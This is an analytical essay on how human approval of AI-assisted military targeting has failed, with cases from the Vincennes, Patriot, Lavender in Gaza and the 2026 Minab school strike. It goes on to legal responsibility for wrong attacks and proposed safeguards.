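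Human misreading and poor interface design both contributed to the shootdown. Misplaced trust in automation seems to have mattered little, though the crew did trust each other's reports. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If he was right, the default category mattered more than the famous mistakes, because the aircraft would be treated as hostile unless someone proved within five minutes that it was harmless.

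The flight path and timing are well established because the ship recorded its data. Crowe's judgement about blame is less secure. He had given the public the first account of the incident, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he wrongly described the airliner as diving, outside its air corridor, and faster than it was.

### Patriot, 2003

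During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, Fox News reported, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which then bombed the battery's radar.

Patriot classifies what its radar detects, and in one of its modes it fires by itself. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified the aircraft as incoming missiles. The operators had little on their screens to contradict this. The electronic system for telling friends from enemies "performed very poorly", as it had in training exercises. The batteries also had such weak links to other radars and headquarters that each could be "very much alone".

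The board's public summary doesn't give the time available for each decision. It describes the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and the operators as trained to trust the software, which makes sense against a heavy missile attack. It also doesn't specify whether an operator approved each fatal shot or only failed to stop it, so Patriot may be partly a case of a human on the loop.

Iraq's missile attack was light, and Patriot batteries engaged only nine missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms alongside nine real ones, and an operator who trusted it would have been wrong about half the time. The batteries' true error rate was evidently lower, but two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were against aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory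 gives the same figure for Patriot's friendly-fire rate and calls it unacceptable.

Operators might have caught the errors if they had kept in practice. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that some of the skills operators needed to track aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training that concentrated on ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, along with changes to the software, displays and training.

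The full report is classified, and the board conceded that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. CNAS (2017) calls the causes a complex mix of human and machine failures. Misplaced trust clearly played a larger part than it did on the *Vincennes*. Believing the computer would have helped Rogers's crew, whose radar data was right, but the Patriot operators had already learned to do something close to that.

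### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, described Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to mark people as suspected militants. They had shared the account with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). An earlier system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), marks buildings instead of people, dozens in a day, according to Common Dreams. The Conversation reports that a third program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when people Lavender had marked returned home, often to their families.

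+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* reports that the Israeli army's AI system of the same name marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers told the magazine that the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. They said officers could adopt its lists without thoroughly checking why someone was on them or looking at the raw intelligence.

In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer said he would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Longreads adds that the army knew the system made what it regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list of 37,000 people, 3,700 were on it by mistake. One officer spending 20 seconds on each person could get through the list in about 206 hours, while spending ten minutes on each would take over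 6,000 hours.

A reviewer who checks only whether the target is male will catch a wrongly marked woman but not a wrongly marked man. The reviewer would have almost no chance of noticing that a civilian such as the baker had been wrongly marked, however carefully he checked the sex recorded in the file.

The number of civilian deaths the army permitted in each attack may have mattered more than the errors in the list. Two of the magazine's sources said that in the early weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Among 100 junior men on the list, about ten would be there by mistake, but at a limit of 15 deaths per target, the rules would allow up to 1,500 bystanders to die in attacks on all 100. That figure is a maximum, and many strikes will have killed far fewer than 15. But an officer could check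 every name perfectly and still approve up to 15 bystander deaths per target within the rules.

The Israeli military says that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military didn't deny that Lavender exists. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an officer who approves a bombing after 20 seconds has formally made a decision. They differ on whether that decision involved any real judgement.

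The system's existence is therefore fairly well established, but how officers used it is less certain. The account relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had first-hand experience. The 20-second figure is one person's description of his own practice, not an average. In December 2024, The New York Times supported the claim that the rules were permissive, reporting that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. But its report was about Israeli strikes in general, so it doesn't confirm how officers reviewed Lavender's lists. The total death toll in Gaza also doesn't show how many people died in attacks that began with a software recommendation.

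### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of how it happened comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg for an article the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

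The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed it as a Guard facility. Staff entered it into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and it came out as one of the targets recommended for the first day. Maven didn't discover the site, and Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports no evidence that the system malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school.

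The people who reviewed the file could see the old classification and possibly old pictures. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite imagery about seven years old. Newer evidence was easy to find. Walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows painted walls and a football pitch. The school had its own website. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the database used for targeting.

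#### How long did the reviewers have?

Nobody has published how long the person who approved the strike spent on it. The officials told Bloomberg that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and that before this war they did much of that work in several minutes with Maven. The White House wanted an overwhelming first blow, and US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but most of the review comes earlier, so the rate doesn't show how long people had to review each target. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, people usually check a fixed target of this kind again 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

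Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Even if only 50 people worked 40-hour weeks in 2003, they would have had about 52 working hours per target, compared with about five minutes for one person working 12 hours a day for two weeks. Sankar was praising his company's product, and he was describing only planning, so other people may have spent longer on checks. But if his numbers are roughly right, the planners can't have done much checking themselves.

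#### Did AI cause the strike?

Former military officials told Albergotti that people were to blame, because over many years analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to enter this information in the database. On this view, better use of AI could have prevented the attack, since software can compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Reviewers who notice an anomaly would normally ask for such a comparison, but it's unclear whether anyone did here.

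The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a larger role for the software. They said some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why the staff expected this. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

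These accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake, and it went uncaught partly because other people thought a machine was checking for such mistakes. Minab looks like a real example of the problem in the discussion of targeting chains, where engineers and analysts each assumed that someone else had checked the evidence. Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that it was at least natural to expect such a check.

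Civilian-harm specialists could have provided another human check. They had routinely reviewed such sites in recent years, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of their teams. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. The officials weren't sure that a review would have caught the mistake.

#### What is established

The United States hasn't publicly accepted responsibility for the Iran school strike. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried it out and that their failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would use. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials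 meant to withhold the Pentagon's own findings until after the midterm elections.

The age of the school and the changes to the site are well established, because anyone can check them in commercial satellite images. The claim of over-reliance on Maven rests on unnamed officials. There is not yet a detailed public record showing that a person made the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired general, has offered only his opinion that a human did, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

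There is much less evidence about the other strikes. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number of targets hit at 13,000 after a month, while Democracy Now! gives 11,000 for American strikes alone at about the same time. These figures show the pace of the campaign but not how many targets were wrong or how many came from an algorithm. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time and uses Anthropic's Claude, a language model, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. The 60% figure has little relevance to Minab, where the error was in a database entry about a fixed site. The drafted justifications could matter more, because an approver might mistake a finished legal argument for a lawyer's assessment.

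The UN mission also condemned an American strike on a sports centre in Lamerd on the same day, but that finding is not evidence that AI nominated the target. Iran's attacks on American forces and oil tankers in the Gulf likewise belong in a record of AI-assisted targeting only if someone shows which systems Iran used.

### Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack

Some Ukrainian drones use software called terminal guidance for the last part of an attack. An operator watches the drone's video, picks out a vehicle and locks on to it. The software then keeps the vehicle in view and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The operator makes the decision to attack when locking on. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes about 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. If the link has been lost, the operator can't call off the attack when a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

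Here a person chooses the specific target, usually after seeing it, so he exercises more judgement than someone who approves a name on a list. He can still misread a poor picture, and the software might lose the vehicle and follow a similar one.

Fully automatic target selection is harder. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are under camouflage, so someone still has to find most of them. His figure covers missed targets, not attacks on the wrong ones. No public inquiry comparable to those on *Vincennes* or Patriot has examined how often an operator's lock led to a wrong attack, so there is little evidence so far from Ukraine on whether the final decision protects civilians.

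### When human judgement worked

The clearest case is that of USS *Sides*, another American warship tracking the airliner that *Vincennes* shot down. Its crew judged the aircraft non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before *Vincennes* fired, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, a secondary account that cites the ship's data and testimony. A day earlier, the crew of USS *Halsey* had warned away, without firing, what they took for a threatening Iranian F-14.

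The crews of *Sides* and *Vincennes* assessed the same aircraft at the same time and reached opposite conclusions, which is as close to a controlled comparison as a war is likely to provide. The comparison is imperfect because *Vincennes* was fighting boats and *Sides* had come under Rogers's tactical command, so the captain of *Sides* didn't carry the same responsibility for the decision. Still, people outside the *Vincennes* control room, who weren't hearing its reports of a descending F-14, were able to reach the right conclusion.

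The analyst who noticed changes at Minab in 2019 was also right, seven years before the attack. Human review can detect an error and still fail to prevent an attack if the finding doesn't reach the person who decides.

Software can sometimes check people's work, too. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Maven's new function has caught some anomalies that human reviewers might have missed. There is no independent count of these, or of how many good targets it flagged by mistake. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, gives reason for caution about such claims. It found no evidence that early American use of AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which increased. AI may not have caused the increase, because the number or type of strikes could have changed at the same time.

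Reviewers have probably stopped many other wrong attacks, but these cases rarely become public. A refused strike leaves no deaths or damage for journalists or inquiries to investigate, and the file is usually secret. Often nobody ever finds out whether the refusal was right, because the target goes on with his life whether he is a civilian or a militant. The record of *Sides* survives because investigators were studying the ship that fired.

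The good reviewer in the invented example stops 80 of 100 wrong attacks, but the public can learn only about the 20 she approved, so her record would look like a series of failures. For the same reason, we can't use the cases here to estimate how often people prevent wrong attacks. We can still learn from them how review fails, as long as we remember that investigators picked them because something had gone wrong.

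### Why did the final decision fail?

Four causes recur. The Gaza entries depend on the officers' accounts being accurate, and the Minab entries depend on officials' descriptions of an unpublished inquiry.

| Case | Too little time | Shared bad data | Permissive rules | Pressure to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Yes, under five minutes | Yes, the whole room heard "F-14" and "descending" | Partly, an unknown aircraft counted as hostile | Yes, the ship was in a battle |
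| Patriot | Probably | Yes, the software's wrong classification | Partly, a largely automatic protocol | Partly, training to trust the software |
| Lavender | Yes, about 20 seconds for one officer | Yes, no need to look beyond the list | Yes, high limits on civilian deaths | Likely, but less well documented |
| Minab | Partly, a compressed schedule | Yes, the outdated database | Partly, the civilian-harm review was optional | Yes, a demand for a massive first day |

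The table does not include the wars in which Ukrainian operators and others use terminal guidance, because there is no well-documented wrong attack from them to classify.

Too little time is the most obvious cause, but it was probably decisive only on the *Vincennes*. With another two minutes, someone might have noticed that the altitude readings were going up. But the aircraft was approaching at six miles a minute, and Rogers believed he had to fire before it came within range to attack him. In Gaza the army chose to keep its reviews short. It faced no similar deadline with the men on Lavender's list, and it could have spent ten minutes on each name by approving fewer names.

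Shared bad data is the only cause that clearly applies to all four cases. It is also the hardest for an approver to notice, because every screen and every colleague gives the same wrong information. At Minab, spending more hours with the same database would not have helped, but a few minutes with a search engine might have saved the school. Approvers needed a source that didn't share the error. The crew of *Sides* was such a source for *Vincennes*, and the analyst's 2019 note was one for Minab, but neither the crew's information nor the note reached the person who decided.

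Permissive rules are a different problem because they can lead to civilian deaths even when the reviewer makes no mistake. If the reported Israeli limits are accurate, officers who followed them could approve strikes that they expected to kill many civilians. Perfect software and a whole day to review each file would not prevent the deaths that the limits allow. It would be misleading to count those deaths as errors that the final decision failed to catch.

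Pressure to approve is the least documented of the four, partly because it seldom leaves a written record. It can also cause the other three. The demand for a huge opening assault on Iran shortened the time for finalising targets, and a commander who needs 1,000 targets has less reason to welcome a reviewer who wants to remove one. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. An officer who rejects a target works against that purpose, and nobody may ever find out if the rejection was correct.

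## Who is responsible when a person approves a wrong attack?

When an officer approves an attack that kills civilians, investigators at least know who approved it. This is one of the main arguments for keeping a person in the process. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports an assurance from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. But being recorded as the approver doesn't make an officer guilty, because guilt depends mostly on what the officer knew.

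In the example of the baker whose phone travelled with a militant's, software nominates him as a militant and displays a confidence score of 94%. An officer looks at the file for 20 seconds, sees nothing odd and approves an attack on the house. The attack kills the baker and four relatives, and could lead to four kinds of claim.

| Against whom | What a prosecutor or claimant must prove | When reliance on the system may excuse |
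|---|---|---|
| The officer | He meant to attack civilians or, under some rules, knowingly took a serious risk of it | He honestly believed the baker was a militant |
| His commander | She had effective control over him, knew or should have known of his crime, and failed to prevent or punish it | He committed no crime, or nothing had warned her |
| Those who built or approved the system | They knowingly helped with a crime, or breached a professional or contractual duty | They disclosed the error rate, or couldn't foresee how troops would use the system |
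| The state | Its forces carried out the attack and broke a rule | They did everything feasible to verify the target |

### What did the officer know?

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intentionally directs the attack at them. A mistake about the facts is a defence if it means he lacked that intent, and the statute doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable. An officer who trusts the software blindly therefore has a better defence than one who half suspects it is wrong. But an officer can't defend himself by arguing that he thought the software's recommendation made the attack lawful, because that is a mistake about the law, which is rarely a defence.

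The deaths of the four relatives raise a separate charge of launching an attack knowing that it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. If the software predicted that the target would be alone, the officer didn't know the attack would cause such harm. If it predicted four other deaths, he did know, and he can't blame the software for his own judgement that killing one junior militant justified killing four bystanders.

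The case is harder when the officer knows that the list contains errors. Suppose his instructors told him that one name in ten is wrong. He can reasonably think that any particular man on the list is probably a militant. But if he approves 100 names and catches no errors, the chance that all 100 are militants is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000 if the errors are independent. He can therefore be practically certain that some of the people he approves for attack are civilians, without knowing which ones.

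Courts have used different standards for this kind of knowledge. ICC judges have generally required awareness that the result was virtually certain, and prosecutors charge particular attacks, so a 10% risk to the baker would probably fall short. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter with attackers. In its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo, it held that a wilful attack on civilians includes a reckless one, but not a negligent one. An officer who accepts a one-in-ten risk when he could easily have checked might be reckless by that standard.

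National military law can also punish carelessness. In the United States, for instance, negligence is enough for dereliction of duty, so the officer's mistake excuses him only if it was reasonable. His working conditions then become part of his defence. If his orders allowed 20 seconds per file, it's hard to call him derelict for spending only that long.

### Can the commander be guilty if the officer isn't?

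Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Under the Rome Statute, it's enough that a military commander *should* have known about the crimes, which is a lower standard than the one for the officer. That standard seems to suit a commander who lets her staff click through a list, but the doctrine also requires a crime by a subordinate. If the officer honestly believed that the baker was a militant, he may not have committed one, and then she isn't liable under this doctrine either. The software can't count as the guilty subordinate, because only people can commit crimes.

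She could still be liable for her own decisions. Suppose she ordered her staff to approve 1,000 names by evening, knowing that 100 were wrong and that nobody would have time to find them. The Rome Statute covers people who commit crimes through someone else, even if that person is innocent. A prosecutor would still have to prove that she had the required intent, but she knew much more about the risk than the officer did.

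The excuse also gets weaker with repetition. Once she learns from an inquiry that the system misidentifies relatives and neighbours as militants, she can't plausibly claim that the next such mistake surprised her.

### The people who set the threshold

The engineer who chose the confidence threshold may know the error rate better than anyone, but she has never heard of the baker. Under the Rome Statute, a person is guilty of assisting a crime only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and an engineer who wanted the software to find militants had no such purpose. A criminal court also cannot normally combine the engineer's knowledge with the officer's act to convict either of them. The tracing condition for meaningful human control is meant to prevent situations where one person understands the system and another answers for its use.

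According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September 2026, the legal adviser of IHLYI, a non-governmental organisation, said in Geneva that individuals in private companies who design, program or test autonomous weapons could be responsible if their conduct meets the standards for responsibility under international law. However, their conduct will seldom meet those standards.

Officials who buy and approve the software also have duties. During procurement, they specify how people will interact with the system and carry out legal reviews, according to a description of a procurement briefing published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). An official who hid a bad test result could face discipline or worse. One who accepted a known error rate in good faith probably wouldn't, even if that choice led to far more deaths than the officer's 20-second decision.

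Companies have further protection. Since the Supreme Court decided *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988, American military contractors have generally not been liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. Contracts can also divide duties in ways that users don't know about. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users' understanding of tools such as Maven often differs from the contract, according to the Los Angeles Times. An analyst and a company could then each honestly blame the other for not checking the baker's phone data. Heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a call at the 2026 REAIM summit for rules that define responsibility across the whole chain of command and the system's life cycle.

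### Why the state has fewer excuses

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and a claimant doesn't have to find a guilty individual. But someone must prove whose forces attacked. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike on the Lamerd sports centre to the United States, although US Central Command had said in March that its forces launched no strikes into the city on the day of the attack, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

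The state can then reply that its forces did everything feasible to verify the target. But it can't plead ignorance as easily as the officer can, because the state includes the analysts as well as the officer. Suppose an analyst had recorded that the man was a baker, but in a database the officer couldn't see. The officer would have a good excuse, but the state wouldn't, or at least shouldn't, because it decided not to connect the databases.

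A state that broke the law owes reparation. The baker's surviving family will probably find it hard to enforce that duty, since foreign courts usually grant states immunity and international courts need the state's consent to hear a case against it. Any money would come from the treasury, so the people who set the pace of the reviews might not notice it.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers worried about such cases before any of these systems existed. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own rules of behaviour, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can still predict what it will do. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible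 for some of the harm they do.

Robert Sparrow (2007) applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots*. He considers three candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns, the less its choices can be attributed to them. The commander ordered its use, but if the weapon really chooses its own targets, blaming the commander for them seems unfair. The machine can't be responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

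The usual objection is that people are always responsible for deploying a weapon. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that whoever sends an autonomous weapon into battle is accountable for that decision, even if nobody controls a particular engagement. An artillery commander is likewise responsible for firing a shell. This is a good answer when the failure is foreseeable. A commander who knows that a weapon misidentifies buses as armoured vehicles, and releases it beside a bus station, is at fault for releasing it, whatever it then hits.

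When a system makes hundreds of targeting decisions a day, the number of mistakes is quite predictable even if each mistake may be unforeseeable, and somebody accepted that number. Defenders of deployment can say that a failure nobody could have foreseen was an accident, and that accidents don't always have a culprit, but I find this less convincing for such a system. Still, being responsible for accepting a 10% error rate is different from being responsible for killing the baker, and the criminal law described above deals mostly with the second kind of responsibility.

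SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security* quotes the diplomats' version of the objection, that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This is true, but it could still be that no person is responsible either.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but they thought it was closed because of a light on their control panel, which showed only whether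 the valve was receiving power.

A death in Arizona in 2018 also fits, though not perfectly. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors saw no basis for charging the company, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, so the objection is only that she bore nearly all the criminal blame.

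Giving an officer final authority can close Sparrow's responsibility gap, but it can also put the officer in the crumple zone. If a drone had chosen and attacked the baker by itself, it would be unclear whom to blame. If an officer has to approve the attack, there is a person who knew he was authorising a killing. But it is fair to blame him for the mistake only if he could have avoided it. In the invented example of 1,000 nominations, even a reviewer with unlimited time caught only 3 of the 60 civilians who looked like militants in the data, so punishing her for missing the other 57 would be punishing her for bad luck.

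A criminal court would probably acquit the officer who approved the attack, because she lacked the necessary knowledge. Her army could still end her career, and the press could publish her name. The responsibility gap in criminal law would then remain, even though she took the blame elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This is right about the approver but doesn't account for a commander who deliberately sets up a review that can't work. That commander can't use a lack of control over each attack as a defence, because she caused it.

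### What the Geneva paragraphs add

The December 2025 GGE on LAWS text has five paragraphs on accountability. States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about LAWS. States must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command, and must prevent and suppress violations. They must also have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents. They should give personnel guidance and training on what the systems can and can't do.

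The training provision could matter most in court. An officer who has been taught that one name in ten is wrong cannot claim that he was unaware of the error rate. If he was never taught this, his superiors have to explain why.

When delegations discussed these paragraphs on 2 September, they disagreed partly about who should investigate. According to the United Nations transcript, Mozambique wanted each state to determine its own mechanisms, Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", and Ukraine said that the duty to suppress violations isn't exclusively a domestic matter. An army that investigates itself has some reason to stop at the officer who approved the attack rather than investigate the people who bought the software and set the pace.

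Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed that states keep records such as operational logs so that they can reconstruct how a weapon functioned. In the baker's case, a court couldn't tell whether the officer was reckless or misled without a record of the score, the evidence on the screen and the 20 seconds. Investigators would also need to trace the weapon back to an accountable person, but the United Kingdom pointed out that "traceable" generally means only that a system's data and decision logic can be reconstructed.

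The paragraphs add little new law if, as Türkiye maintained, "must" refers only to existing obligations. Neither they nor the rest of the text applies to an officer who approves names from decision-support software.

### Minab as a test

The Minab school strike is the best current test of whether anyone is held responsible for such an attack. According to The Straits Times, the UN mission concluded that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. These are criminal law terms, but the mission applied them to a state. To convict an individual, a prosecutor would have to show that that individual was aware of the risk. The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg don't seem to have mentioned this intelligence. An approver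 who had it might have a different defence from one who saw only an old database entry.

President Trump said in June that "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school. If he is right, that rules out a charge of intentionally attacking civilians, but not one of recklessness or negligence.

Pentagon investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that the disaster came from an accumulation of small decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. That may well be accurate, but this kind of finding leaves nobody to charge. None of these reports mentions a prosecution or names the person who approved the strike.

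Congress may force some disclosure. The Straits Times reports that a House bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final report within 30 days of completing it. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing, and it could delay the deadline by leaving the report unfinished. The International Criminal Court is unlikely to take up the case because neither the United States nor Iran is a member. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction, but the United States would be very unlikely to hand over its officers.

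American precedents suggest that discipline is more likely than a trial. After a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime, on the grounds that the attack was unintentional. After a mistaken drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the military punished nobody. In both cases, it knew which people had made the decisions.

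## What would make the final decision effective, and what would it cost?

Punishing an approver after a wrong attack does little good if she had no way to catch the mistake. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Various measures could make approval more effective. Most seem to have no published test on a working targeting crew, so the case for them rests on laboratory experiments, past failures and arithmetic.

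### Before anyone approves an attack

A commander's check goes out of date, and a defect in a weapon can cause the same error many times before anyone notices. Limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements address both problems.

According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, the ICRC wanted the Geneva text to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, but a warehouse is one only while the enemy uses it or intends to. The warehouse can become a civilian object again between the launch and the strike, and the ICRC argued that this risk is much lower for objects such as tanks. Limits on area and duration reduce the risk of similar changes in the surroundings. A cap on engagements limits the damage from repeated errors, though it doesn't make any single strike more accurate. For example, an armed drone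 that mistakes tractors for tanks can destroy only two tractors if it has to stop after two strikes.

The ICRC added that such limits reflect what armed forces already do with weapons of all kinds. This suggests that armed forces can work within the limits, but it does not show how much harm the limits prevent. The drawback is that some targets get away, or somebody has to send a second weapon after them.

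Software that recommends targets could have similar limits. An approval could lapse after three hours unless somebody looked at the target again, and the software could leave out any building that nobody had checked against an image from the past year. The second rule would have kept the Minab school off the list until an analyst had seen a new image. If a database held 20,000 sites and each check took 15 minutes, one round of checks would take 5,000 hours, or only about a year's work for three analysts.

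#### Testing the crew with the software

A test of the software alone measures how often its nominations are wrong, but not how often a crew would notice. To measure that, testers have to give the crew files whose correct answers the testers already know. They could adapt the aircraft experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?*, which used practice rounds to measure each participant's baseline before giving any advice. A targeting crew could review old files at a wartime pace, first without the software's advice and then with it.

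Such a test needs many files. If one nomination in 50 is wrong, testers need 2,500 files to get 50 wrong ones, and one reviewer spending ten minutes on each file would need about 417 hours. If she caught 40 of the 50, her measured detection rate would be 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be from 70% to 90%. Testers could save time by making half the files wrong, but reviewers who expect mistakes probably look harder for them, so the crew would seem better than it is.

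Delegates in Geneva disagreed about how realistic tests have to be. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use, while the United Kingdom thought simulations unnecessary if other methods could establish how a system performs. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) cautions that even realistic simulations only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, meaning those that always respond to the same input in the same way. People can also respond differently to the same input, so a test of a crew can only give an estimate.

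The US Senate committee's defence bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that autonomous systems work as anticipated in realistic conditions and against opponents who adapt. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill isn't law. Senate Democrats blocked it in July in protest over the Iran war, and it had not advanced by the autumn recess, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*.

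#### Training on known failures

Knowing how a particular system fails probably helps more than general warnings about AI. An analyst who has seen the detector mistake 30 crane lorries for launchers knows what to look for. In the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions from an automated aid, but they still missed events it hadn't flagged. Crews may need to practise without the software to get better at noticing such events, which would also preserve the kind of skills Patriot crews had lost. One training day a month takes up about 5% of a crew's working time, and the crew has to repeat some of the training whenever an update changes the mistakes the software makes.

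### At the moment of approval

The obvious remedy for hurried approval is a minimum time per file. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which time pressure didn't make people follow wrong AI advice more often, but did seem to make the resulting errors worse. The researchers thought the first result might be due to how they had simulated the pressure. In targeting, the size of errors might matter most for numerical estimates. Suppose the software predicts two civilian deaths and the right figure is ten. The wrong prediction could sway any officer, but one with time might raise the estimate to seven and a hurried one only to three.

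A cap on approvals per hour is probably better than a minimum time for each review. Under a ten-minute minimum, an officer can open a file, do something else and click "approve" when the timer runs out. A cap of six approvals an hour gives the same average, but lets her spend two minutes on a launcher in an empty field and half an hour on a house. If the cap counts only approvals, refusing a target doesn't use up her allowance.

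More time won't save the baker whose phone travelled with a militant's, because nothing in his file would clear him. For cases like his, the rule has to forbid approving an attack on a person, or on a building civilians might use, without at least one piece of evidence that the software didn't use. At Minab, the school's website would have been enough to show that the building was a school. This measure requires more time and surveillance than any of the others. A drone that watches the baker's house for a day can't watch anything else, and finding someone who knows him could take weeks. Sometimes there will be no such evidence, and then the rule forbids the attack even if the man is a militant.

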